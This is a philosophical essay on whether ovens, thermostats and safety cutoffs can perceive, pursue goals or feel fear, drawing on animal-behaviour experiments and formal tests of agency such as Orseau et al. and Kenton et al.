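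An oven that combined readings of moisture, core temperature and appearance would come closer to robust tracking, much as Dennett's thermostat did when he gave it an eye and an ear. But the signals would have to correct one another, so that a misplaced probe made the estimate somewhat worse without determining by itself when the cooking stops. If the oven's program stopped the cooking as soon as any one of the three signals looked right, each sensor would add another way of stopping too early.

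Sterelny also asks how many things an animal can do with the information it has. He calls a representation *decoupled* if it isn't tied to any particular behaviour, so the animal can use it for many different actions. He thinks an animal with only one cue could in principle have decoupled representations, but that this is unlikely in practice. Even a sophisticated oven does rather badly by this measure, because it can use its estimate of doneness only to adjust the heat, end the cooking and display a time. The cook can use the displayed time for many other purposes, such as deciding when to boil the potatoes or call the family to the table.

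### The same crust under a different lamp

In a 2010 book, the philosopher Tyler Burge distinguished perception from *sensory registration*, in which a state of a creature reliably goes along with some stimulus and may help the creature respond to it. As the philosopher Schwarz summarises the theory, an organism perceives when it attributes properties to objects in its surroundings. This requires *constancies*, such as those for shape, colour or distance, but not language.

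A constancy is a capacity to keep track of one feature of an object while the stimulation reaching the senses changes. A white plate still looks white when you carry it from a sunny window to a dark corner, although much less light reaches your eyes. Your visual system has to distinguish a white plate in the shade from a grey plate in the sun, even though both may send the eye the same light.

The cutoff has no constancies, because it responds only to the heat at its own surface, whatever the state of the oven. Burge would count this as sensory registration at most. The core probe has none either, since it responds the same way to 63 °C in the middle of a joint and 63 °C near the edge.

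A forecast based on the rise in temperature does slightly more, because it distinguishes two joints that give the same reading at a particular moment. A constancy also requires the same answer from different readings, and a camera is the best candidate for that. If the oven's lamp yellowed with age, a program that only compared colours would rate every cake as browner than before, whereas one that allowed for the lamp would give the same result for the same crust. Gupta and colleagues flipped and rotated some of their training pictures, which should give their system a very modest constancy by making it less sensitive to the dish's orientation.

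It doesn't follow that the camera system perceives anything. Burge's theory is about organisms, and he accepts talk of representation only where scientists need it to explain what a creature does. Very simple devices can also have constancies. A kitchen scale that subtracts the weight of the bowl shows the same figure for the same flour in any bowl, but few people would say that it perceives flour. Burge could presumably answer that subtraction explains everything the scale does, so nothing is left for perception to explain. The question is then whether something similar is true of the camera system, whose calculations are much longer but no more mysterious. A reviewer of Burge's book *Origins of Objectivity* also objects that his arguments concentrate too much on vision and neglect what is distinctive about the other senses. This makes the theory harder to apply to ovens, because most of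 them sense heat and moisture and can't see.

### When someone else has done the judging

A device without judgment can perform a task that may seem to need it. Grace (2020), in *Automated intelligence is not AI*, gives the toaster as an example. People may once have made toast by holding bread near a fire, repeatedly checking how done it was and moving it as needed. A toaster holds the bread at a fixed distance from a predictable source of heat for a fixed time. Grace suggests we could say that the toaster's shape embodies a lot of intelligence, or that intelligence went into designing it, but the toaster itself is not intelligent.

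More generally, she distinguishes between applying flexible intelligence to a problem as it arises and using an inflexible system that happens to suit the problem exactly. People often start with intelligence because they can apply it to anything. If the problem keeps coming up, a tool that suits it exactly may be worth the effort of making.

The toaster relies on a timer, the same method that left the large roast cold in the middle. A timer works for toast because slices of bread are much alike, though it works less well for a slice straight from the freezer. In Sterelny's terms, sliced bread makes the toaster's environment more transparent. Whether a device needs anything like judgment therefore depends on how much the food varies. "It judges when the toast is done" describes the toaster's job without explaining how the toaster does it.

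The same applies to the core probe, which ends the heating at a fixed limit much as a one-shot cutoff does. It can seem to judge the roast because the cook has recognised the meat as beef, chosen 63 °C and found the thickest part. If the cook puts the probe in a chicken without changing the setting, the oven will still stop at 63 °C, which is 11 degrees below the official minimum for poultry.

The cutoff relies on an inference too, so inference alone doesn't separate it from the doneness-judging oven. A hot metal sheet is only a sign of danger, and a badly mounted cutoff can open when there is none. An engineer had to infer that 155 °C on the sheet was a good enough sign, but did so a single time, for all ovens of that model, and the switch only applies the result. An oven that combines several cues infers something new about each joint, for example that this one is thick and needs another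 37 minutes. That estimate can be wrong even when all the sensors are working, which makes it a much better candidate for a representation than the bend in a metal disc.

This doesn't mean that the oven learns. Once engineers train and install a model, its internal settings may never change. The picture-making program that Gupta and colleagues describe has about 8.7 million of these settings. If nobody updates them, the same photographs will always lead to the same decision, and croissants that burn on Monday won't change what the oven does on Tuesday. The model is then a fixed rule, though far more elaborate than the pellet's. Whether such a rule can be intelligent is a separate question.

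Bosch says its forecasts improve with experience because its cloud system gets data from a growing number of households. That may well count as adaptation, but it happens outside the oven and mainly affects the time on the display. If the internet connection fails halfway through a cake, the forecast disappears, but the moisture sensor can still end the bake.

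## How could one test whether a device pursues an outcome or only reacts?

A thermostat that only follows a switching rule keeps an oven near 180 °C, and so would a system that was trying to keep it there. When everything works normally, nobody can tell from the switching alone which kind of system it is. To find out, an experimenter has to change either how valuable the outcome is or which action brings it about, then see whether the behaviour changes too.

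### Spoiling a rat's reward

A hungry rat that presses a lever for food may do so because it knows that pressing brings food. Or earlier rewards may have left it with a habit of pressing whenever the lever is there, and the food may no longer play any part. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, ran two experiments that separate these possibilities:

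1. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food. The rats also received a second kind, which arrived whether or not they pressed.
2. They gave the rats an aversion to one of the foods. For the experimental group it was the food they had earned by pressing, and for the control group it was the free food.
3. They returned the rats to the lever and delivered no food at all.

The rats that had come to dislike their earned food pressed less than the others, whether they had received the two foods on separate days or alternately within each session. Later tests confirmed that the two groups' aversions were about equally strong, so a stronger aversion in the experimental group didn't explain the difference in pressing.

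Psychologists call this procedure outcome devaluation, and it depends on withholding the food in step 3. If pressing had still produced the disliked food, the rats could have learned to stop by trial and error. Without the food, they had to combine two things they had learned separately, that pressing brings this food and that this food is now nasty. Behaviour counts as goal-directed if it declines after the outcome is devalued, and as a habit if it continues regardless.

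Researchers can also devalue a food by letting an animal fill up on it, without making the animal ill. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice had 45 minutes before each test to fill up on a liquid food. On one day it had the flavour they had earned by pressing a lever, and on another a different flavour. After limited training, the mice pressed the lever less when they had filled up on the earned flavour.

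The same animal can pass the test early in training and fail it later. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* describes a long series of studies in which devaluation affected animals' responses after moderate training but not after extensive training. Dickinson suggested that this happens because an overtrained animal no longer experiences any connection between changes in how much it responds and changes in what it gets, not because of the amount of practice itself. The test therefore shows what controls one animal's lever pressing at one stage of its training, and can't be used to classify rats or lever pressing in general.

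An outcome devaluation test can also be hard to interpret. In *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) trained 16 thirsty rats to pull a chain and then press a lever, or the reverse, to earn a drink. After 15 sessions with water, the rats worked for sugar solution in a single session. Eight received an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill, right after that session. The other eight received it six hours later, too late to put them off the sugar. In a test the next day, without any drink, the rats injected right after the session performed the second action less than the others did, but performed the first action about as often.

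It would be odd to conclude that half of the routine had a goal. In a second experiment, Balleine and colleagues injected all the rats immediately and let half of them taste the sugar again before the test. This reduced the first action but had no effect on the second. The rats apparently had to find out by tasting it that they now disliked the sugar before this could affect what they did at the start of the routine. The action next to the reward seemed to depend on a more direct, conditioned reaction. So an animal may fail the test because it hasn't yet discovered that the outcome is worth less, and it may respond less without having worked out what its action would achieve. (The psychologist Robert Rescorla had found that rats could change their choice between a lever and a chain without a second taste, so the need for one is disputed.)

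The safety cutoff would fail any version of the devaluation test. If the owner turned an old oven into a kiln and wanted it as hot as possible, the cutoff would still open at 152 °C. The thermostat's switching does change as soon as the cook decides that 180 °C is too hot and turns the dial down. But the dial directly changes the temperature at which the contacts open, so turning it is more like rewriting the rule than devaluing its result. Adams and Dickinson changed only the food, without directly altering the rats' tendency to press.

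The reward-trained oven guard is a harder case. This imaginary device learned to unlatch a vent and then open it because a cooler oven earned it 10 points, and on Butlin's account it has a goal. Suppose the engineers replace that reward with a 10-point penalty, but test the device before it has lost any points. Its stored estimates are still close to 9 for unlatching and 10 for opening, so it carries on like an overtrained rat. It would cut the estimate for opening only after opening the vent and losing points, from 10 to 0 at the first correction. A guard that stored what each step leads to, and reassessed the value of that result before acting, could stop as soon as it was told about the penalty. Learning from past results is therefore different from acting now for the sake of a result, though people use the word "goal" for both.

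### The wasp that supposedly never learns

Fabre kept moving a digger wasp's cricket, and she inspected her burrow forty times as a result. The wasp (*Sphex*) has become a standard example of an animal that only reacts. Keijzer (2013) found in *The Sphex story* that the evidence had been mixed from the beginning. Cognitive scientists mostly took the story from a 1963 book by Wooldridge, an engineer, who said that the wasp "never thinks of pulling the cricket straight in". His likely source was a popular book by H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and G. P. Wells. The next sentences in that book reported that an American wasp dragged her prey straight in after a few trials, but Wooldridge left that out. Dennett repeated Wooldridge's version for decades, and the writer Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that seems intelligent but is mechanical.

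In a study by the entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham, the American wasp gave up the extra inspection after they had moved her grasshopper four times on the first day, four times on the next, and seven times on the last. Later researchers counted up to twenty repetitions in one species that hunts caterpillars, but no more than three or four in a related species.

The most systematic test that Keijzer describes is Jane Brockmann's, published in 1985. She moved the prey of 31 wasps to 15 different places around the burrow, one after another:

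- Twelve wasps repeated the inspection all fifteen times.
- Ten broke the routine and pulled the prey in.
- Five gave up looking for it.
- Four didn't finish for other reasons.

When she retested 14 wasps, four stayed stuck in the routine and five broke out of it.

The wasp may have a good reason to repeat the inspection. Some wasps use the trip inside to turn round before dragging the prey in. Brockmann thought that returning to the entrance each time was almost certainly useful, because prey can get stuck if the wasp pulls it in backwards. The wasp could also be checking again for parasites. An observer who doesn't know what the repeated step achieves can't tell whether the wasp has failed to notice the trick or is taking a sensible precaution.

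The self-resetting cutoff in the oven with the stuck thermostat is at least as repetitive, since it opens every 33 minutes and never tries anything else. But opening is the right response each time, because the thermostat is still stuck. The better evidence that the cutoff only reacts is that it would open even if opening did no good, and you can't learn that by counting repetitions.

### Which description predicts better?

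*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns Dennett's intentional stance into a calculation. Any system that receives inputs and returns outputs one step at a time can be described in two ways. Described as a *device*, it follows a rule linking inputs to outputs. Described as an *agent*, it tries to maximise something and is assumed to usually choose the best available action. The paper compares how probable the observed behaviour is under each kind of description.

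They start by giving both an equal chance. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence, then gives

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / (P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)).

Each probability on the right is an average over many possible descriptions. The device's average covers every input-output rule under consideration, while the agent's covers different goals and error rates. In the most general version, each extra bit in a description (a single 0 or 1 in a computer's code for it) halves its weight, so shorter descriptions count for more.

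To test this, Orseau and colleagues moved a triangle around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device sees only what is directly in front of it and remembers only its last move. It can therefore face 24 situations, and with four possible moves in each, there are about 10^14 fixed rules it could follow. An agent has one of four goals, each to reach a particular balloon. The table gives each description's score, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the triangle's path. Lower is better, and a score one point lower means the description gave the path 2.7 times the probability.

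| What the triangle did | Device score | Agent score | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent, by about 940 to 1 |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would have done | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Headed for one balloon, then changed course for another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
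| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, with 92 per cent probability |

The agent that changed course did well only because Orseau and colleagues allowed it to switch goals. When it had to keep one goal throughout, its score was 92.1, and the result favoured the device description. The 92 per cent for random movement is less impressive than it looks, because neither description fits well and the formula is based on the assumption that one of them is right. Someone might say that the triangle that turned at walls wanted to avoid them, but that goal wasn't among the four included in the formula.

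Orseau and colleagues place the thermostat on a "knife edge" between reacting and pursuing an outcome. The rule "if the temperature is too low, start heating" and the goal "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple, and they always predict the same switching, so more data can't separate them. If the goal description were three bits shorter, it would start with an advantage of 8 to 1 and still have the same advantage after a year of observation.

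Their example of a fixed rule well suited to a description in terms of goals is a part of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. This part takes in a position and returns a move. Writing out how it does so would require a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short. The same reasoning might favour describing the doneness-judging oven as having a goal, since "it stops when the food looks the way the cook chose" is much shorter than a list of several million settings. But the rules of Go define winning exactly, whereas the formula for the oven would need an exact definition of food that looks right, which might take about as many bits to write as the oven's program.

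The choice of how to measure simplicity can also decide the result. A device's rule can be "work out which action best serves this goal, then do it", which is longer than the goal alone only by the fixed length of the program that works out the action. If that program takes 20 bits, the odds in favour of an agent can never exceed about a million to one, however long the device behaves purposefully. Orseau and colleagues suggest also counting the time a description takes to compute, which penalises rules of this kind. They then worry that everything may start to look like an agent, so they propose penalising goals more heavily. They accept that the answer depends on the observer's assumptions, which is why they call their definition of agency relative.

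### Changing what an action does

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. If we consider only what a system actually does, Orseau and colleagues' method might wrongly classify the rock as an agent, because it is perfectly suited to stopping the water. Kenton and colleagues also point out that when a system has only a few possible behaviours, each already has a very short description, so describing the behaviour by a goal can't be much shorter. Both problems affect a one-shot cutoff, which can only stay closed or open once.

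Their own proposal is that an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. (A policy is a rule for choosing actions.) The rock wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. Their simplest example of an agent is a mouse that stands between two squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go only 75 per cent of the time. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

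0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

against 0.30 if it chooses left. If someone moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, these figures change places, and a mouse that has found this out should go left. It should also go left if the cheese stays where it was but the ice now sends it the wrong way 75 per cent of the time, because trying to go left has become the best way of getting to the right.

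To apply the test to a system whose workings are unknown, an experimenter lists the relevant quantities, here the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese. Each has a *mechanism*, which determines how it depends on the others. The mechanism for the mouse's choice is its policy. The procedure is then, in outline:

1. Change one mechanism while holding the others fixed, and see whether the policy changes in response. The change has to last for many trials so that the mouse can learn about it.
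2. Repeat the test after disconnecting the choice from its effects. If the mouse's choice no longer affects where it goes, it has no reason to respond to a change in where the cheese is. A policy that still responded wouldn't be doing so for the sake of the cheese.
3. Disconnect each effect from whatever follows it. If the mouse's position has no influence on whether it gets cheese, the mouse should stop adapting to the ice. Position therefore mattered to it only as a means.

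The last step could help answer Taylor's question of whether a thermostat's goal is the temperature of the disc, the air in the oven or a baked cake. If cakes baked equally well at any oven temperature, the thermostat would keep switching, but a cook would stop adjusting the dial, which suggests that the cook's goal is the cake.

Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure identifies agents and their goals correctly, but only under strict assumptions. Among other things, every agent must always choose the best policy for its goal and never switch between equally good policies without a reason. The experimenter must be able to change every mechanism, and the agents must be able to find out about the changes. Real animals can be far from meeting these assumptions, as with Brockmann's wasps, only some of which adapted.

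An installed thermostat fails the test because it would go on switching by the same rule if someone altered the heater so that it cooled the room. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would do this, so Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat *together with the process that created it* is an agent. Similarly, they consider the training process in reinforcement learning an agent, but generally not the policy it produces once training has ended. Butlin would say that the oven guard keeps its goal when the engineers switch off its learning, while Kenton and colleagues would say that the guard is then no longer an agent by itself.

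### Ten decisions after rewiring the heater

Suppose a technician rewires the example oven so that the command "on" runs a cooling unit and "off" runs the heater, but leaves the controller unchanged. If the controller is an ordinary thermostat and the oven is at 170 °C, it commands "on" and keeps doing so as the oven gets colder. If the oven is at 190 °C, the thermostat commands "off", so the heater runs continuously and the temperature climbs towards 420 °C until the cutoff opens. The falling or rising temperature is evidence that the wiring has changed, but the thermostat cannot use it.

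Now suppose that the controller's type is unknown, that it can receive messages, and that the technician tells it about the change. The *rule* hypothesis is that the controller commands "on" when the oven is too cold and "off" when the oven is too hot. The *goal* hypothesis is that it gives whichever command will bring the oven closer to 180 °C. Both hypotheses allow for errors in 5 per cent of decisions.

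Before the rewiring, the two hypotheses predict the same commands. Each correct prediction has a probability of 0.95 on both, so a thousand of them leave the odds where they started. After the rewiring, the goal hypothesis predicts "off" in a cold oven and "on" in a hot one. A reversed decision of this kind has a probability of 0.95 if the goal hypothesis is true but only 0.05 if the rule hypothesis is true, so it favours the goal by 19 to 1. If the errors are independent, ten reversed decisions favour it by

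19^10 ≈ 6 × 10^12, or about six trillion to one.

Someone who had thought the rule a million times more likely than the goal would now think the goal about six million times more likely than the rule. Ten decisions that weren't reversed would shift the odds by the same factor toward the rule.

This enormous number is correct only if the errors are independent. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the technician also accidentally crossed the controller's output wires. That single fault would make a controller with a fixed rule give ten reversed commands in a row. This possibility alone limits the odds in favour of the goal to about a thousand to one, however many decisions follow.

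The calculation also compares only two hypotheses. A controller with one extra rule, "if told that the wiring is reversed, reverse every command", would pass all ten trials. To exclude such a controller, the experimenter needs changes that nobody could have prepared a rule for, such as a heater that responds ten minutes late or a third command that works better than the other two. A system that handled many such changes would also come closer to meeting Bennett's unity condition.

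The camera-guided oven does no better than the thermostat on this test. If its "stop" command turned the heat up instead, the oven would still give the command when the croissants matched the chosen picture, and would burn them.

### A cutoff that also stops the fan

The rewired heater isn't much of a test for a safety cutoff, which has no second command to switch to. A fairer test is one in which the right response is to do nothing, because a cutoff can do that. Suppose the oven has a fan that blows cool air over the electronics, and the cutoff's wiring means that opening it stops both the heater and the fan. The metal sheet on which the cutoff sits can then reach 155 °C in two ways (the other temperatures are illustrative):

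- The thermostat has stuck and the heater is running. Opening the circuit stops the fan, but it also removes 2,400 watts of heating. The sheet may get a little hotter at first, but then it cools.
- The cook has just switched the heater off after a very hot bake, and heat stored in the oven walls is still reaching the sheet. If the circuit stays closed, the fan keeps the sheet from getting any hotter and soon cools it. If the cutoff opens, the fan stops, and the sheet climbs to 180 °C before it cools.

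The cutoff opens in both cases, whereas a system that was trying to keep the sheet cool, and knew about the wiring and the state of the heater, would open only in the first.

With the same 5 per cent allowance for errors, opening in the second case favours the fixed rule by 19 to 1. A one-shot pellet has then melted, so it can't be tested again. Testing ten pellets from the same batch could bring the odds back to six trillion to one, but only if they count as ten trials of the same device and don't share a fault.

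This result is evidence against the cutoff having a cool sheet as its goal, but the goal could instead be an open circuit, which it achieves both times. To test that, an experimenter could solder a wire across the contacts so that parting them no longer breaks the circuit. The pellet would still melt at the same temperature, and the contacts would still part. When they part therefore doesn't depend on whether parting them cools the sheet or opens the circuit.

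An engineer who learned about the fan would give the fan a separate power supply, so the cutoff together with its design process passes Kenton and colleagues' test, as the thermostat and its design process do. On their own, both devices fail because neither would change its rule if its action had different effects. The test therefore doesn't reproduce the earlier contrast between the thermostat, which keeps correcting the temperature, and the cutoff, which acts only once.

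### How much of the system to include

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that whether a quantity counts as a decision, a goal or neither depends on which other quantities the model includes. If the model leaves out a real decision but includes its direct effects, the procedure labels those effects as decisions. Suppose somebody studies many oven designs, notices that the switching rule always suits the type of heater, and leaves the engineers out of the analysis. The thermostat's switching will then look like a decision, although the engineers chose the rule to suit the heater.

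When a human and a robot share exactly the same goal, the procedure wrongly assigns all their decisions to one agent, a mistake that Kenton and colleagues hoped to correct in later work. It might also merge a cook and an oven guard if both were trying only to get the roast to 63 °C.

It is also unclear where a system's rule ends and its inputs begin. When the technician tells the controller about the rewiring, we can say that the message changed its policy, or that its policy stayed the same and always included a response to such a message. A person's brain might likewise count as following one extremely long rule that covers everything anyone could ever tell them. Kenton and colleagues' repeated trials help somewhat, because the mouse changes its policy in response to earlier trials, not to anything it can see in the current one. But an observer could still treat the whole series of trials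 as one long input, and nothing in the mouse's behaviour would show that this was wrong.

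## What would it take for a device to be afraid?

If a controller reversed its commands after a technician rewired the heater, we would have some reason to think it had a goal, but not that it was afraid. When people are afraid, danger puts them into a state that changes what they do, and they also feel something. Anderson and Adolphs (2014), in *A Framework for Studying Emotions Across Phylogeny*, define an emotion as a state of the central nervous system that certain stimuli trigger and that changes behaviour, body and thinking. They treat the feeling as one more effect of this state, and think some animals may have the state without the feeling.

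The psychologist William James argued in 1884 that we feel afraid because we run from a bear, rather than running because we feel afraid. If he was right, a cutoff would have to sense its own opening before it could be afraid, and neither a pellet nor a disc does that. Many psychologists count both the feeling and the bodily reactions as parts of an emotion. A device is more likely to qualify as afraid under Anderson and Adolphs's account, at least if a control circuit can substitute for a nervous system.

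### Four marks of an emotion

Anderson and Adolphs list several features that they think emotions share across species, and that help to tell emotional behaviour from a simple reflex:

- *Scalability*: the state comes in degrees, and a stronger state can bring on different behaviour. An octopus relies on camouflage while a threat is some way off, but squirts ink and jets away when it comes close.
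- *Valence*: the state is positive or negative. Darwin noticed that opposite emotions tend to produce opposite postures, and the simplest such pair is approach and withdrawal.
- *Persistence*: the state outlasts whatever set it off. A person's heart rate and stress hormones can stay high for many minutes after a threat.
- *Generalisation*: a state that began in one situation affects behaviour in others. Honeybees that experimenters had shaken hard responded more pessimistically to an ambiguous smell. Many different stimuli can also lead to the same state, and the state can have many different effects.

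Experiments on learning suggest a reason to think that a state comes between the stimulus and the response. A mouse may jump when it gets an electric shock. If a tone regularly comes before the shock, the mouse learns to react to the tone, but it freezes instead of jumping. If learning had simply attached the old movement to a new trigger, the tone would make the mouse jump.

The review *Animal emotion* calls definitions of this kind prescriptive. Researchers choose some key features of human emotion and define the word by them. Nobody has to accept the definition, but it gives us features to check for.

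### Shadows over hungry flies

In *Behavioral responses to a repetitive shadow stimulus express a persistent state*, Gibson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2015) looked for such a state in fruit flies. They shut flies in an arena, repeatedly passed a dark paddle overhead to imitate a predator, and tracked their movements on video. In some trials the flies were hungry and had gathered on a patch of food.

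The shadows made the flies run faster, hop more and occasionally freeze, and these effects grew with the number of passes. The shadows also drove flies off the food even though, as Gibson told Vice, they were starving. This suggests that the state was negative and that it carried over into feeding. Thornquist, in *Can flies feel fear*, reports that the flies kept running or hopping for 10 to 20 seconds after the threat had gone and were reluctant to return to the food for nearly a minute. They stayed away longer when more shadows had passed.

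Thornquist also points out that only a small fraction of the flies hopped, and that the increase in speed was fairly small. The flies' delay in returning to the food is the most persuasive result, because a reflex should end soon after its trigger.

Gibson and colleagues could reproduce the behaviour with a model called a leaky integrator. Each shadow adds something to an internal level, which then gradually drains away. To see how this works, let each shadow add one unit, let half the level drain every 20 seconds, and let a fly return to its food when the level falls below 0.5. (These numbers are illustrative.) If a share r of the level remains when the next shadow arrives, the level just after the nth shadow is

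L = 1 + r + r² + … + r^(n−1).

After one shadow, the fly waits 20 seconds. After five shadows a second apart, L is about 4.7 and the fly waits 64 seconds. If the five shadows come a minute apart, most of the level drains between them, so L is only 1.14 and the fly waits 24 seconds.

Experiences other than shadows also produce such effects. *Behavioural and neurogenetic evidence for emotion primitives in the fruit fly Drosophila* reports that flies' movements in an open arena changed more the longer the flies had been isolated, deprived of mating or shaken beforehand.

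### The cutoff under the same marks

| Mark | Fruit fly under the paddle | One-shot cutoff | Self-resetting cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalability | Yes. More shadows bring more running and hopping. | No. It opens fully or not at all. | No, for the same reason. |
| Valence | Probably. The fly gives up food it needs. | No clear sign. It has one movement and no opposite. | Very little. It opens and closes, but neither amounts to approaching or avoiding anything. |
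| Persistence | Yes. The fly stays away, then calms down. | Only in the sense that it stays open for good. | Yes. It stays open for some time after the sheet falls below 155 °C. |
| Generalisation | Yes. The shadow disrupts feeding too. | No. It responds to heat and nothing else. | No, for the same reason. |

Anderson and Adolphs were looking for a persistent state that goes on influencing what an animal does next. The one-shot cutoff seems persistent because its pellet stays melted, just as a broken vase stays broken, but the device does nothing afterward for that state to influence.

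In the oven with the stuck thermostat, the self-resetting cutoff stays open for about 12 minutes in each cycle. During that time it is much like the fly that hasn't yet gone back to its food. The metal sheet under the cutoff is also a leaky integrator, because heat from several bursts in quick succession adds up and then drains away into the kitchen. Warm metal fits the leaky-integrator model too, so a good fit is weak evidence of an emotion by itself. The case for an emotion in the fly depends on the other marks, and on their appearing together.

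It wouldn't be hard to build a device that had them all. Engineers could give the imaginary oven guard a stored number called "alarm". Each warning would raise the number, which would otherwise halve every ten minutes. While the number was high, the guard would react to weaker signals, block new programmes and use more drastic methods. While it was low, the guard would let new programmes start and would not react to brief hot spells.

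Anderson and Adolphs warn that programming a robot to imitate emotional behaviour doesn't give it the state behind the behaviour. But the guard's alarm state does cause its behaviour, and an experimenter could confirm this by setting the number directly, much as neuroscientists use light to switch on chosen neurons in a fly. Anderson and Adolphs also allow that engineers may one day build approximations to emotion states, once biologists understand how brains encode them. They offer the marks as a place to start looking for emotions, not as a complete definition. The guard shows why that matters, because someone can accept that it has an alarm state and still doubt that it is afraid of anything.

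### Danger to whom?

The alarm lacks a connection to anything that matters to the guard. According to appraisal theories, which Anderson and Adolphs discuss as a rival to their own, an emotion involves continually evaluating what is happening, and fear involves evaluating it as a danger. The fly's predator would eat the fly, but the guard loses nothing if an overheated oven ruins a roast or burns down a house.

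The one-shot cutoff is an even stranger candidate, because it protects the cook by ruining itself. Self-sacrifice doesn't rule out fear. A father who runs into a burning house may be terrified for his child and for himself. But because the child matters to him, he would be relieved and turn back if he learned she was safe at a neighbour's. The cutoff, however, opens in the same way whether or not there is a house left to protect.

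Rust is bad for a car because it stops the car from working, but the pellet is designed to melt, so melting isn't bad *for* it in the same way. Even if some events were good or bad for the pellet, we could say they mattered *to* it only if they made some difference to how it behaves.

### A mouse that has never met a hawk

People who deny that the cutoff can be afraid often argue instead that its response is hardwired. Yilmaz and Meister (2013), in *Rapid Innate Defensive Responses of Mice to Looming Visual Stimuli*, provide good evidence that this can't be the right reason. They put laboratory mice one at a time into a box 48 cm square, with a computer monitor covering most of the top and an opaque nest in one corner. After ten quiet minutes, a black disc appeared overhead and grew from 2 to 20 degrees across in a quarter of a second, roughly from the width of a thumb at arm's length to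 that of a spread hand. It stayed that size for another quarter of a second, and the display repeated this 15 times, with half-second pauses.

Most of the ten mice ran for the nest, and three set off within 250 milliseconds, before the disc had finished growing. The mice that didn't run froze, often until the display ended. None had been trained, and mice responded the first time they saw the disc. The response was also specific to the kind of disc. None of another ten mice ran within a second when shown a white disc that grew, a white disc that shrank, or a dark disc that dimmed without changing size.

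A mouse's response to a hawk is a clear example of a built-in response to danger, but few people would conclude from this that mice can't be afraid of hawks. Anderson and Adolphs point out that the connection between a trigger and an emotion can be inherited or learned. Either way, a state with all four marks may lie between the trigger and the response. A built-in response also may not be present from the start. In *Development and experience-dependent modulation of the defensive behaviors of mice*, 11 of 12 mice aged 16 days didn't flee from a looming disc, though some froze.

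The experiment doesn't show that the mice *were* afraid, either. Yilmaz and Meister write that the response can be viewed as a reflex, as fast and reliable as the narrowing of the pupil in bright light. The review *The neural circuits of innate fear* similarly takes the speed as a sign that the brain does little processing first. But Yilmaz and Meister also found that their mice at Harvard always fled while some at Caltech froze, and they suspected that different housing had left the animals in different internal states. If so, the response depends partly on the mouse's experience over the preceding weeks, which makes it less like a reflex. An ageing pellet that trips early is also affected by its history, but through wear rather than a change of mood.

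### LeDoux's objection

The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux objects to using the word "fear" for any of these states in animals, because he defines fear as the conscious feeling of being in danger. The review *Tackling challenges in the study of animal emotions* describes his alternative, "survival circuits", a broad category of brain systems that detect and respond to challenges. He has also suggested dropping the word "emotion" from science. Other researchers use the term "fear-like" to avoid taking sides on whether the animal feels anything.

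Part of his evidence comes from people. A threatening picture shown too briefly to notice can make a person's heart race or palms sweat, even though they report no fear. People may also feel fear without the amygdala, a small structure deep in the brain that is central to the defensive reactions of rats and mice. A woman who had lost her amygdala to disease handled snakes and walked through a haunted house without fear. But in 2013 Justin Feinstein and colleagues reported that she and two similar patients panicked when they breathed air containing 35 per cent carbon dioxide. So the best-known defensive circuit isn't needed for every feeling of fear, and its activity may not be enough to produce one.

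LeDoux thinks the loose use of "fear" does practical harm. He argues that drug researchers have often gone wrong by expecting that a drug that makes rats less inclined to avoid a threat will also make anxious patients *feel* less anxious.

A *functionalist* holds that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, so anything that plays the role of fear is fear. Anderson and Adolphs reply to LeDoux along these lines, though they limit the claim to emotion states and leave feelings aside. They point out that biologists have learned a great deal about vision from animals without first solving the problem of conscious visual experience. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* adds that we can work out that a person is colour-blind from what they can and can't tell apart, without sharing their experience. The carbon dioxide patients are compatible with functionalism too, because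 more than one circuit might play the role of fear.

Much of this dispute is about the word "fear", but not all of it. If the feeling is something beyond the role fear plays, as LeDoux's critics sometimes allow, no list of signs can show that it is present. Gibson said in Caltech's *Do fruit flies have emotions* that his work could not settle whether flies have feelings. LeDoux's vocabulary is also quite useful for the cutoff, because it lets us say that the switch and the mouse both detect and respond to danger without treating that as evidence of fear in either.

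### A coward on two wheels

The best-known frightened machine is Vehicle 2a, a very simple cart from a series that the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg imagined in his 1984 book *Vehicles*. It has two light sensors at the front and two driven wheels. *Emergent robot behaviour and simple data charts* describes the left sensor as driving the left wheel and the right sensor as driving the right wheel. More light makes a wheel turn faster.

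Suppose a lamp stands ahead and to the right, so that the right sensor drives its wheel at 14 cm a second and the left sensor drives its own at 10. If the wheels are 10 cm apart, the cart turns left at

(14 − 10) / 10 = 0.4 radians, or about 23 degrees, a second.

Braitenberg's Vehicle 2a swings away from the lamp and slows down as the light on its sensors fades. Vehicle 2b has its wires crossed, so it turns towards the lamp and speeds up until it hits it. Braitenberg, quoted on a page of University of Sussex teaching material, says that both carts dislike the lamp and that 2b seems to want to destroy it. He describes 2a as a "COWARD, you would say".

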